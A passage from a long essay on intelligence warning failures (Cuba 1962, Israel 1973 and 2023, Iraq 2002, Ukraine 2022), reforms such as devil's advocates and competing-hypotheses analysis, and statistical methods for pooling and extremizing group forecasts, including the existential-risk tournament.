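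The Board of National Estimates, the senior panel in Kent's office, had already told him that the danger of American intervention outweighed the advantages of an offensive build-up, according to the State Department's *Telegram 75341 from McCone, September 11* (1962). The Board also doubted that the Soviets were trying to hide anything, because so much information was leaking out of Cuba. It said that a sudden crackdown on refugees and legal travel would be a strong sign of concealment.

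The presence of SA-2 sites was not strong evidence of strategic missiles, because the Soviet Union had agreed to supply 14 sites to Indonesia without sending such missiles. The sites' locations in Cuba were stronger evidence. Lehman notes that, in retrospect, two groups of sites surrounded the areas where the Soviets planned to put the missiles, so McCone's reasoning turned out to be correct as well as his conclusion.

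McCone was less certain at the time than he later claimed. On 17 October he wrote in his *Memorandum for Discussion During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962), available from Teaching American History, that he had predicted the missiles in at least a dozen reports. In his cables from France, however, he described a "hunch" on 7 September that the United States might face short-range, portable missiles, and on 10 September he thought it "quite possible" that medium-range missiles would follow once the air defences were complete. The missiles arrived before the defences were complete. One successful forecast without a stated probability is weak evidence of whether McCone was generally a better forecaster than the people who disagreed with him.

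McCone's dissent was valuable mainly because he asked for more evidence. He urged frequent reconnaissance in his cable of 7 September, and after returning to Washington he pressed for flights over the parts of Cuba that nobody had photographed for a month. By then CIA analysts had matched the two convoy reports and asked for photographs of San Cristóbal. Both efforts led to the flight of 14 October.

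### The rule for reopening an estimate

The Board did not revise the estimate between 19 September and 14 October, even though the convoy reports had arrived. Kent explains that the Board reopened an estimate only if the subject was still important and the new evidence was firm and showed a significant departure from the original judgment. It would not normally reopen one just to change "probably" to "almost certainly". His office and its partners produced 50 to 80 estimates a year, while some ten thousand items of current intelligence came in, so without such a rule they would have been revising estimates every day.

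The rule works badly for an improbable disaster, because inconclusive evidence can multiply a small probability several times. Suppose the chance of missiles is 5%, and a report arrives that is four times as likely if missiles are there as if they are not. The probability rises to 17%. A second, independent report of the same strength raises it to 46%. Neither report is proof, so an analyst who waits for proof leaves the estimate at 5%. Most reports from Cuba deserved far less weight, because similar ones had come in when there were no missiles. The convoy reports were stronger evidence, because the first witness described objects that resembled a known Soviet medium-range missile and the second report agreed in many respects.

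The Board also had reason, by its own criteria, to reconsider its estimate. In late September the Cuban government told Western correspondents that they needed special permission to go outside Havana. Two weeks earlier, the Board had told McCone that a crackdown much like this would be a strong sign of a secret build-up.

Kent thought the early October evidence justified at most a softer phrase than "highly unlikely" and a sentence or two about the new uncertainty. He doubted that this would have stirred the government to urgent action, and argued that officials received new information anyway through current intelligence reports. Lehman shows that restrictions kept most such information out of those reports. From mid-August, the CIA's current intelligence staff could not publish anything on missile bases until photographic interpreters had checked it. In September the agency heads, fearing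 leaks, also barred formal publications from carrying reports on offensive weapons without their approval. Lehman estimates that without the ban, Kennedy might at most have learned of suspicious activity around San Cristóbal slightly more than a week earlier.

### Wrong odds, bad luck or neglected consequences

If analysts wrote 60 estimates a year, each with one well-judged 5% forecast, an average of three of those unlikely events would happen every year, and each would look like a failed forecast. Whether the 5% was a mistake therefore depends on what the analysts could have known on 19 September.

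There is a limited case that the agencies should have given deployment a higher probability. The Soviet submarine patrols off Indonesia, the pace of the build-up and the untested belief about Soviet expectations all pointed that way. In February 1963 the president's advisory board on foreign intelligence went further, blaming a "malfunction of the analytic process" and attaching 35 examples of warning signs. But it had chosen those examples after the event from a mass of reports, which makes them look clearer than they did at the time. A careful analyst might have said 10% or 20% in September. That would have been a better forecast, but deployment would still have been "unlikely", and the agencies would still have looked wrong in October.

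The analysts also gave too little attention to consequences, which would have been a fault even if 5% was exactly right. They wrote in the body of the estimate that the possibility of missiles "must be examined carefully", but their conclusions did not repeat this advice or mention the warning signs that the Board had given McCone. They could have called the deployment improbable, said that this judgment assumed Soviet leaders expected a strong American reaction, and listed what to watch for. Kent's objection to worst-case estimates would not apply, because this wording would not exaggerate the probability.

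The effect of the omission is uncertain. Lehman found no sign that anyone had used the estimate to argue against reconnaissance flights, and senior officials had discussed the possibility of missiles in August without it. Weather was bad on 20 of the 26 days it took to complete September's flights. But Lehman was a CIA officer reviewing the CIA's own performance, and his account also contains some evidence that the omission mattered. Nobody had told the current intelligence officers about the August discussions, so they knew of the question only through the estimate, which described a Soviet missile base in Cuba as most improbable.

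## Later warning failures and the reforms they produced

The Cuba estimate depended on an assumption about how Soviet leaders saw their own risks. Similar assumptions misled Israel about Egypt in 1973 and about Hamas in 2023, and several European governments about Russia in 2022. In 2002, the US made the opposite error, confidently concluding that Iraq had weapons it did not have. In response to the earlier failures, governments adopted procedures for challenging an agreed judgment, mostly without testing them first.

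| Case | What analysts estimated | Main assumption | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, 1973 | Low probability of war | Egypt would wait for enough air power to strike deep inside Israel | Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October |
| Iraq, 2002 | Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was probably rebuilding its nuclear programme | Iraq had kept its weapons and was hiding them | Searchers found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme |
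| Ukraine, 2022 | Washington and London expected an invasion, while Paris and Berlin doubted it; most expected a quick Russian victory | Doubters thought an invasion would cost Russia too much; many others thought Ukraine could not hold out | Russia invaded on 24 February and failed to take Kyiv |
| Israel, 2023 | Hamas would not launch a major attack | Hamas was deterred and did not want a full-scale war | Hamas attacked on 7 October and killed about 1,200 people |

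### Israel in 1973

The Agranat Commission (1974), Israel's official inquiry, blamed the 1973 failure mainly on a theory that officers called "the conception". The theory held that Egypt would not go to war until it could attack Israel's main airfields and paralyse its air force, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. This made sense if Egypt intended to defeat Israel outright. But President Anwar Sadat planned a limited attack across the Suez Canal, which his troops could make under the cover of anti-aircraft missiles on the Egyptian side.

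Just before the war, a source told Israel that Egypt's new medium-range missiles were not yet operational and would not be used in the attack, according to a document in the Israel State Archives. The source added that the Egyptians were surprised by Israel's lack of response.

Military intelligence explained the Syrian build-up as defensive and the Egyptian one as an exercise, although the forces at the front were larger than ever before. On 5 October its analysts began to have doubts, but still called the probability of war "low" and even "lower than low". At about 4:30 the next morning their director, Eliyahu Zeira, finally warned that war would begin at 18:00, but it began at about 14:00.

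The army's plans made this error much more damaging. Israel relied on reservists, and Zeira had promised enough warning to call them up in an orderly way. The commission found no basis for this promise, but the army had trusted it so completely that it had no detailed plan for holding both fronts with regular troops alone.

Only one organisation in Israel assessed intelligence for the government, so ministers had no second opinion to compare with Zeira's. Dissent inside that organisation was also risky. Keinon's *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning* reports that an officer was reprimanded for predicting a Syrian attack.

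The United States made the same mistake despite having several intelligence agencies. On 4 October the agencies jointly called major hostilities "unlikely for the immediate future", and a CIA bulletin on the day of the attack described a Syrian military adventure as "suicidal". Penney's *Intelligence and the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* quotes the American postmortem, which called the agencies' conclusions "starkly" wrong.

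### Iraq, Ukraine and Gaza

US agencies had good reasons to suspect Iraq in 2002. It had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and hidden parts of its programmes from inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War. But the suspicion was hard to disprove, because analysts could take a failure to find weapons as a sign that Iraq had hidden them. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the 2003 invasion, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

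The US Senate's intelligence committee concluded in 2004 that analysts assessing whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction had treated ambiguous evidence as proof because of a shared presumption, and that the agencies had not used their existing procedures for challenging assumptions. A committee of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, found that Israeli intelligence had also had little success in determining whether Iraq had such weapons.

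The 2002 estimate recorded some dissent. The State Department's intelligence bureau argued that the evidence for a nuclear weapons programme was inadequate, and the Department of Energy disputed that Iraq wanted its aluminium tubes for centrifuges. Both were right, but no agency dissented from the judgment that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, which was wrong.

From late 2021, American and British officials warned that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. General Thierry Burkhard, the French chief of defence staff, later told *Le Monde* that his country's services had thought a conquest would be too costly and that Russia had other options. Analysts had reasoned similarly in 1962, when they concluded that an opponent would not do something because it looked like a bad idea. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began.

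Washington did much worse at predicting how the war would go. In March 2022 Scott Berrier, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told senators that he had questioned the Ukrainians' will to fight and had been wrong. The Biden administration had made the opposite mistake in Afghanistan, where the government collapsed in August 2021, faster than US officials expected. Thomas Scherer recalls that failure in *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a review for the foreign-policy think tank fp21. Satellites and intercepted messages can show preparations for an invasion, but they give less evidence of whether an army will fight. An agency that correctly predicts an attack may therefore deserve little extra trust when it predicts what happens afterwards.

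Israel had unusually direct evidence before Hamas attacked in October 2023. Bergman and Goldman reported in the *New York Times* that November that Israeli officials had obtained Hamas's attack plan more than a year earlier, but thought it too ambitious for Hamas to carry out. In July 2023 an analyst warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan, and a colonel dismissed her concerns. The Israeli military's own inquiries, released in February 2025, found that the army had misjudged both what Hamas wanted and what it could do.

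### Devil's advocates and red teams

A devil's advocate argues against the prevailing view, whether or not they believe the opposing case. After the October 1973 war, Israeli military intelligence created a unit to do this. William Colby, then head of the CIA, wanted something similar in the United States. Colby's staff spent more than a year on the idea and met strong resistance (Marchio 2023, *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*).

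Some officials said people playing a role drift towards extreme positions, and that everyone else knows they are acting. Others asked what policymakers were supposed to do with an argument that its author might not believe. George Carver, who oversaw the officers responsible for national estimates, pointed out that majorities are sometimes wrong but not always.

In February 1975 General Samuel Wilson, one of Colby's deputies, proposed a compromise:

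1. Carver's office would appoint a senior officer as devil's advocate when a paper was unusually important, contained clearly controversial judgments, or could do serious harm if wrong.
2. The advocate would develop the opposing case while others wrote the paper, and would seek out real dissenters in the agencies.
3. If a mistake could do very serious damage, the advocate and the officer responsible for the paper would report in writing to Colby or to the board of agency heads.

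Wilson's procedure would have suited the Cuba estimate well, because it accounted for both the probability of an error and the damage the error could do. Marchio found no record that Colby ever acted on it.

Members of a red team work out what they would do if they had the opponent's aims, resources and beliefs, then compare the result with the official estimate. The term has since become looser. Two days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, George Tenet, then head of the CIA, ordered the creation of a "Red Cell" whose papers were meant to provoke thought rather than to be authoritative.

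A red team's usefulness depends heavily on who joins it. In 1976 outside experts re-examined the CIA's view of Soviet strategic forces and aims in the Team A/Team B exercise. Marchio describes the groups that studied missile accuracy and air defence as constructive, but says the group that studied Soviet aims wrote a polemic meant to discredit the CIA's analysts. In 2005 a presidential commission on weapons intelligence recommended that contrarian groups be "licensed to be troublesome", but warned that they must do more than take a harder line. Groups that always argue that the threat is greater will catch some attacks that would otherwise be missed, but will worsen false alarms like the one over Iraq's weapons.

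Such units can lose support as the failure that led to their creation becomes more distant. In September 2025 the US Army removed its designated red-team posts from divisions, according to The Forge's *Farewell US Army's Red Team, Long Live Red Teaming*.

### Structured techniques and recorded dissent

After the failures of 2001 and 2002, a 2004 US law required the new director of national intelligence to conduct alternative analysis. A 2007 directive required analysts, as far as possible, to use structured analytic techniques, which are step-by-step methods for organising a judgment.

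In a key-assumptions check, analysts write down their conclusion, list every premise it needs, and ask why each must be true and what could make it false. They then look for evidence on the premises that matter most and have the least support. In 1973 the list would have included the premise that Egypt would not fight without air superiority. But a group can list a false assumption and still agree that it is sound. Israel's analysts knew about the conception. One of the two men the commission held most responsible testified that he had been willing to reassess it from time to time, but the commission found that his assessments never departed from it.

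Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) is the technique researchers have tested most. The former CIA analyst Richards Heuer designed it to reduce confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. Analysts list all the possible explanations in the columns of a table and the evidence in its rows. They rate how consistent each item is with each explanation, remove evidence that does not help tell the explanations apart, and count the inconsistencies. They judge the explanation with the fewest inconsistencies to be the most likely.

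For October 1973 a simple version might have looked like this (the ratings are invented for illustration):

| Evidence | Egypt is holding an exercise | Egypt is about to attack |
|---|---|---|
| Troops are gathering at the canal | Consistent | Consistent |
| The force is larger than in any earlier exercise | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| Egypt lacks the air power to strike deep inside Israel | Consistent | Inconsistent |

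The method correctly discounts the first item, because troops would gather in either case. The other two produce a tie, so the result depends on the rating in the last row, which restates the conception. ACH makes an assumption easier to see, but it does not establish whether the assumption is true.

The scoring rule is also poorly suited to rare disasters because it ignores base rates and how strongly the evidence supports each explanation. If attacks follow only one build-up in fifty, an analyst should need much stronger evidence for an attack than for an exercise, but the table treats the two equally.

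Recording dissent is simpler. An agency that disagrees with a joint estimate states its own judgment and reasons in the text. The dissents of 2002 gave readers useful information about Iraq's nuclear programme, but they did not correct the main judgment. The procedure could not help with chemical weapons, because the agencies agreed about them.

### Experiments on competing hypotheses

David Mandel and colleagues tested ACH on fifty British intelligence analysts. They randomly assigned half to learn and use it, and let the other half work however they liked. Each analyst estimated the probability that a captive belonged to each of four tribes, using the size of each tribe and twelve clues about its members. Assuming the clues were independent, the correct probabilities were roughly 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%.

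| Result | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Average total of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Average error in each probability | 26 points | 21 points |

Random answers would have had an average error of 33 points. The analysts who used ACH did worse on both measures, but with only 25 people in each group the differences could be due to chance. The ACH group was much better at telling which clues were useful, yet this did not make their probabilities more accurate. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined how the same analysts had used the information and found that those using ACH were less likely to take into account the sizes of the tribes, which were the base rates.

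Real evidence rarely comes with exact percentages, so Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 Canadian graduates evidence in words. Participants first assigned probabilities to terms such as "likely". They then judged whether suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists, using a background check and two informants of varying reliability. This let the researchers compare participants' conclusions with the conclusions that followed from their own probabilities.

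The ACH group showed no advantage on several tests of consistency. Both groups gave conflicting answers to equivalent cases and changed their minds too little in response to the evidence. The participants were not analysts, however, and the experiment measured the consistency of their judgments instead of their accuracy.

Karvetski and Mandel also review earlier trials, most with discouraging results. Whitesmith found in 2019 that ACH did not reduce confirmation bias or the influence of the order in which people read the evidence. In another experiment, ACH users tended to count two perfectly correlated clues as separate pieces of evidence, and pointing out the overlap made this worse. An earlier study by Lehner and colleagues found that ACH reduced confirmation bias among people without an intelligence background but not among analysts. That study had only 24 participants across four conditions,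 so neither finding is reliable.

Confirmation bias may also be less common among analysts than Heuer thought. When researchers gave 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets tables of evidence with the ratings already filled in, only 19% relied solely on supporting evidence, and about two thirds weighed evidence on both sides.

These results are a good reason not to require ACH in the hope of better probabilities. They don't show whether ACH helps analysts think of explanations they would otherwise have missed, because the experimenters supplied all the explanations. RAND's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* offers weak evidence on a related point. In a small sample of intelligence publications, those that used structured techniques covered a broader range of outcomes. But analysts had chosen whether to use a technique, and covering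 more outcomes doesn't mean giving them accurate probabilities.

### Why people discount a standing devil's advocate

Israel still had its devil's advocate unit in 2023. According to Israeli press reports, the unit's head warned several times in the weeks before the attack that Hamas might soon start a conflict, and senior officers did not change their assessment.

Discounting such warnings can be rational, because an officer whose job is to disagree will disagree whether or not an attack is coming. Suppose the chance of an attack is 1%, and a devil's advocate always warns of a real attack but also warns 90% of the time when none is coming. His warning raises the probability only to 1.1%. If an ordinary analyst warns before half of real attacks and only 5% of the time otherwise, her warning raises the probability to 9%.

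This calculation covers only the fact that someone has objected. The advocate may also point to a document or an exercise that others overlooked, and that evidence has the same value whoever found it. Officers who stop reading because the author is paid to disagree will miss it.

Formal opposition can also make a group more confident. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, mattdot's notes on RAND's study, summarises a 2001 experiment by Nemeth, Brown and Rogers. Devil's advocacy did not necessarily make people re-examine their assumptions and sometimes strengthened their preferred view, perhaps because they felt they had heard the other side. Some reviewers of the wider research view devil's advocacy more favourably, and none of this work tested a permanent unit inside an intelligence service.

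The analyst who warned in July 2023 believed what she wrote and had specific evidence, but her superiors dismissed her too, so the events of that year do not show that sincere dissent would have worked better. The problem in both cases was that nobody had to act on a warning. Wilson's 1975 proposal at least required a written report to the top when the possible damage was very serious. A service could go further and require a reply identifying the evidence that would change the main assessment, or an order to collect that evidence. McCone's dissent in 1962 helped in this way by leading to more reconnaissance flights.

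### Adding forecasts to the existing methods

Most of these procedures produce arguments, which are hard to score. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026), a RAND paper published in May, proposes adding forecasting methods to them. Analysts would use numerical probabilities and carefully designed questions alongside red teams, scenario planning and other structured techniques. The paper presents this as a supplement to existing practice, which should make it easier for agencies to accept.

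A red team that thinks an invasion is plausible could turn its scenario into questions with deadlines, such as whether field hospitals will appear near the border by the end of the month. Analysts would give a probability for each and update it as reports came in. The agency could then score the forecasts and learn whether the red team's work had improved them.

The methods that Stebbins and colleagues would combine are not equally well supported. Scherer's review for fp21 found robust evidence for methods that select, train and score forecasters, but little for scenario planning and similar kinds of "foresight". One promising technique is systematically comparing a situation with past cases. In one study, people who did this were right 46% of the time, against 32% for those who did not. Accuracy reached 60% when they used several comparisons or ones they knew from direct experience. Adding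 numbers to a weak technique makes its failures easier to see, although it does not make the technique accurate.

### What famous failures leave out

Inquiries almost always follow failures, so their cases cannot show how often agreed estimates fail. In the spring of 1973 Egypt also appeared to be preparing for war. Zeira's branch judged war unlikely, partly because of the conception, and no war came. Few people outside Israel remember that estimate, although its reasoning was much the same as in October. The Knesset committee that criticised the work on Iraq also credited Israel's services with being among the first to detect Iran's nuclear efforts, a success much less famous than the failures.

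The same selection makes it hard to learn what causes failure. Suppose that agencies issue 1,000 agreed estimates, that 900 of them depend on an untested assumption, and that 5% of estimates fail whether or not they contain one:

| | Estimates | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Untested assumption | 900 | 45 |
| No untested assumption | 100 | 5 |

An investigator who studies only the 50 failures will find an untested assumption in 90% of them and may conclude that such assumptions cause failure, even though they make no difference in this example. Ignored warnings can mislead the investigator in the same way, because people predict many disasters that never happen as well as most of those that do.

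Hindsight also distorts inquiries into warning failures. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about little-known historical events. People who were told the outcome rated it as more likely than people who were not told did, even when he asked them to answer as if they had not known. Members of an inquiry always know both the outcome and which of thousands of reports turned out to matter.

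A fairer study would start with a complete set of estimates, including those that proved correct. Reviewers who did not know the outcomes would check the estimates for untested assumptions, dismissed dissent and missing alternatives. The researchers would then compare the failures with the successes. The Canadian and US accuracy studies described earlier come closer to this than any inquiry, because they scored whole sets of forecasts. Most of the Canadian forecasts proved right, which no one could have inferred from the cases of 1973, 2002 and 2023. But those forecasts mostly concerned more ordinary events, so their success rate cannot simply be applied to warnings of surprise attack.

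## What agreement among forecasters is worth as evidence

Agreement among eight forecasters may be weaker evidence than agreement between two who are unlikely to make the same mistakes. The US agencies that agreed about Cuba in 1962 and about Iraq's chemical weapons in 2002 shared sources and assumptions, so they were likely to be wrong together.

### The effective number of judgments

Suppose that n judges estimate the same quantity and are right on average. Each judge's error has variance σ² (the average squared error), and the errors of any two judges have correlation r. At r = 0 one judge's error gives no clue to another's, and at r = 1 all the judges make the same error. The error of the group's average then has variance

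σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

With m independent judges the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For eight judges with r = 0.5, this is 8/4.5, or about 1.8.

| Judges | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 4.6 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| No limit | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

As the group grows, the effective number of independent judges approaches 1/r, where r is the correlation between any two judges' errors. Even a thousand judges with r = 0.5 are worth no more than two independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985) found in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that the upper limits on precision and value can be very low.

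Experts' judgments are often correlated enough to weaken their agreement as evidence. Gaba's *Question the Consensus of Experts* cites an average correlation of 0.6 between managers' sales forecasts. If their errors were that closely correlated, ten managers would be worth 1.6 independent ones. Cooke's *Wisdom or Madness* (2025) studied 698 experts on 40 panels and found an average correlation of 0.39, measured by where the true value fell within each expert's stated range. By a rough conversion, a panel of 17 would be worth about 2.3 independent experts.

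Whether forecasters' errors are independent makes a large difference for rare disasters. Suppose that the chance of an attack is 5%, and that an analyst is three times as likely to say "no attack" when none is coming as when one is. If eight independent analysts all say "no attack", the chance of an attack falls to about 1 in 125,000. If their errors follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to about 1 in 135.

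Nobody can calculate r from one set of answers, since forecasters may agree because the evidence is clear or because they share a mistake. Cooke found that agreement did not predict how well a panel performed. On panels that were well calibrated overall, experts whose ranges contained or missed the true value on the same questions as their colleagues' ranges tended to be better calibrated, but on poorly calibrated panels they tended to be worse.

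### Where shared errors come from

The simplest reason forecasters make the same error is that they use the same data. A second analyst who reads the same reports can catch the first analyst's mistakes but not a mistake in the reports themselves.

Separate data do not help much if everyone interprets them through the same theory, as Israeli analysts did with the conception in 1973. Scientific panels can have a similar problem because, as Cooke notes, their members have similar training, follow the same literature and often know each other.

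Discussion can add to the problem through herding, in which people move towards each other's answers without learning anything new about the question. Suppose analysts speak in turn, and each has one equally strong piece of private evidence. The first two say that war is unlikely. The third has evidence of war but counts two judgments against it, and so also says that war is unlikely. Later analysts can reason the same way, so ten analysts can agree when their shared answer rests on only two pieces of evidence. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) cites a 2011 study by Lorenz and colleagues in which people who saw others' predictions gave more similar ones, and the crowd could become less accurate.

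Yet discussion improved forecasts in the Good Judgment Project. The two results are compatible, because people who talk can both share useful facts and copy each other. Suppose that discussion cuts the variance of each of eight members' errors from 100 to 60 but raises the correlation between their errors from 0.2 to 0.7. Each member becomes more accurate, but the variance of the group's average error rises from 30 to 44. A group can reduce this problem by collecting private forecasts before anyone speaks.

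Career incentives also push forecasters toward agreement, because an analyst who is wrong alone usually has more to explain than one who is wrong along with everyone else. The Israeli officer who gave the 1973 warning was reprimanded even though he was right. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, a research director at the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a related problem in US intelligence, where analysts had little reason to take part in crowd forecasting efforts because a bad forecast might make them look bad and a good one might be forgotten.

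Finally, organisers can create agreement through their choice of participants. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), 169 experts and superforecasters estimated risks to humanity. According to a passage quoted in the comments on the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup. Worry about such risks is common in that movement. Another commenter reports that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. People recruited this way may lean in the same direction even if they never talk to each other.

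Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks. This may reflect a general outlook on danger, in which case one person's three high estimates are not three separate pieces of evidence.

### Why the XPT debate changed few minds

XPT participants debated for four months, and those whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful won cash prizes. But Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither experts nor superforecasters materially changed the other group's views. Even the most active participants mostly kept their opinions.

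The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3% among AI experts and from 0.5% to 0.38% among superforecasters. The gap in percentage points fell by about half, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times as high as the superforecasters'. Karger is unsure that debate caused the change, because news about AI safety during the tournament may have reassured the experts.

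Karger and colleagues think that participants looked for evidence to support what they already believed, and felt freer to do so on distant questions because nobody would soon prove them wrong. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the long range but not the short range, and overestimated how worried others were. This fits the explanation, but it is evidence about only the worried participants and does not explain why the sceptics kept their views.

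The format probably did not help either. Participants wrote to each other on an online platform, with no required live discussion and nobody to guide them to the source of a disagreement. In the comments on the institute's announcement, one participant, who had about a dozen mostly anonymous teammates, recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the arguments in the meantime. Another wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn.

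Some of the arguments also gave people little reason to change their minds. Karger remembers experts citing the estimates in Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, and superforecasters replying that these were one philosopher's opinion. On other questions, participants revised their forecasts after others pointed out facts they had missed.

If the two groups had disagreed mainly because they knew different facts, four months of exchanging facts should have brought their forecasts closer together. More likely, they disagreed about which general picture of the future to trust, though poor communication may also have kept them from agreeing. The reason for the disagreement affects how their forecasts should be combined.

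### Four ways to combine five forecasts

Suppose that five people give the probability of a disaster as 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% and 20%. Four ways of combining them give very different answers:

| Method | Result | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.5% | The size of the gap between the middle forecast and the others carries no useful information |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.66% | The forecasters have the same evidence and read it with some random error |
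| Arithmetic mean | 4.3% | One forecaster has the right theory, and each is equally likely to be that person |
| Geometric mean of odds, raised to the power 2.5 | 1 in 280,000 | The forecasters have separate evidence and would otherwise have said 50% |

Taking the geometric mean of odds is the same as averaging their logarithms (log-odds), which the Good Judgment Project did before applying its extra factor.

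Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, derive the conditions under which several pooling rules give the correct probability. Averaging probabilities is correct when the forecasts describe alternative cases, only one of which applies. In the example, giving the 20% forecaster's theory a one-in-five chance of being right adds 4 percentage points to the average. Someone who gives that theory a 1-in-50 chance and divides the rest equally among the other four should forecast about 0.8%. The arithmetic mean therefore suits disagreements about theory, but with equal weights one eccentric forecaster can determine the answer.

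The rules also respond differently to extreme answers. If the highest forecast rises from 20% to 40%, the arithmetic mean nearly doubles to 8.3%, while the geometric mean of odds rises only to 0.80%. If one of the 0.1% forecasters says one in a million instead, the arithmetic mean hardly changes, but the geometric mean of odds falls to 0.17%. The median does not move in either case, and it would stay at 0.5% even if the two highest forecasters both said 90%. This helps protect against careless answers, but it is a serious weakness if those two people know something the others don't.

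The median forecast does well on ordinary questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the median was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasters on 38 XPT questions with known outcomes.

### Why extremizing helps on ordinary questions

The Good Judgment Project's extra factor extremizes the combined forecast, which means it moves the forecast further from 50%. A factor of 2.5 raises the odds to the power 2.5. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes averaging log-odds and then extremizing as state of the art.

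That work explains the idea with a coin whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Two experts each see a different flip come up heads, and each forecasts a 2/3 chance of heads on the next flip. The right combined forecast is 3/4, but either way of averaging gives 2/3, which would be right if they had seen the same flip. Extremizing adjusts the average to account for the experts' separate evidence.

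Forecasters in a large tournament usually have partly separate evidence. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) shows that, in its model, moving the combined forecast slightly away from 50% is more likely to improve it than to worsen it. The result does not justify a large move.

### Why extremizing can fail for rare disasters

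The starting point of 50% is reasonable for many tournament questions but not for rare events. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) gives the example of a region where it rains on 20% of days. If the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%, the forecasters have found evidence of rain, so the combined forecast should be above 30%. The usual rule would lower it instead because 30% is below 50%.

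Extremizing away from a base rate b, with a factor k, uses the formula

log-odds of result = log-odds of b + k × (average log-odds − log-odds of b)

With k = 2.5, the five disaster forecasts give:

| Base rate | Extremized forecast |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0004% |
| 1% | 0.35% |
| 0.5% | 0.99% |

The same forecasts count as strong evidence of safety, modest evidence of safety or modest evidence of danger, depending on the base rate. Using a 50% base rate is a mistake because most people who give a disaster a 0.5% chance are largely reporting that such disasters are rare, which everyone in the group already knew. Tammet and colleagues call this counting the prior twice, though with five forecasters it can be counted five times. Multiplying the five odds, as if each forecaster had independently discovered that disasters are rare, gives about 1 in 79 billion. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event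 Forecasts* (2017) avoids this by including the shared base rate in its formula.

A factor that works on ordinary questions may also be far too strong in the tail. Karger notes that most evidence on how to forecast comes from questions whose true probability is between 20% and 80%. In that range, a factor of 2.5 raises a 70% forecast to 89%. Applied to the five disaster forecasts, the same factor divides the probability by about 1,800.

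A tournament may not expose the error, either. Suppose it includes 100 unrelated questions, each with a correct probability of 0.66%. There is about a 52% chance that none of the events will happen, in which case the extremized forecasts will score better than the correct ones.

Overconfidence is another reason to be cautious about extremizing. If two forecasters have separate evidence but each exaggerates their log-odds by a factor of two, Tammet and colleagues' formula gives an extremizing factor of 1, which leaves the average log-odds unchanged. If the forecasters exaggerate more than that, the average should move back towards the base rate. The officials in Friedman's surveys were so overconfident that extremizing their average answer could easily make it less accurate.

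### What the interval around a median measures

Reports of group forecasts often give a 95% confidence interval around the median. This interval estimates how much the median would vary if the organisers recruited another group in the same way. A commenter on the XPT announcement pointed out that, for the risk of human extinction by 2100, the upper end was only about twice the lower end for superforecasters and three times for domain experts. Another commenter explained that the intervals did not include each forecaster's own uncertainty.

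The intervals can't be read as ranges for the true risk, because at least one group's interval must miss it unless that risk is almost exactly 2%. The superforecasters' median was 1%, so an interval whose upper end is twice its lower end cannot go above 2%. The domain experts' median was 6%, so their interval cannot go below 2%.

The confidence interval around a panel's estimate can be narrow even when every member is very unsure. If each member thinks a disputed theory has a 10% chance of being right, and that the risk is 5% if it is right and 0.01% if it is wrong, everyone reports about 0.5%. The interval has almost no width, although every member knows that settling the dispute would multiply the estimate by about ten or divide it by about fifty. Recruiting more people narrows the interval further, since its width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of people,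 but doesn't settle the dispute. Rounding also narrows the interval, because many people choose the same convenient number.

### Pooling whole distributions

Averaging single-number forecasts of a quantity, such as how many people a war would kill, can fail badly. Cooke compared 10,189 expert forecasts with the true values and found that the errors were heavy-tailed, so a few huge misses determined the average. Averaging the experts' medians was almost no better than choosing an expert at random.

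If the true value is 1 and three experts say 1, 2 and 1,000, their average is about 334, which is wrong by about 333. An expert chosen at random is also wrong by about 333 on average. Averaging helps when overestimates and underestimates cancel out, but here no estimate is too low, so nothing offsets the 1,000.

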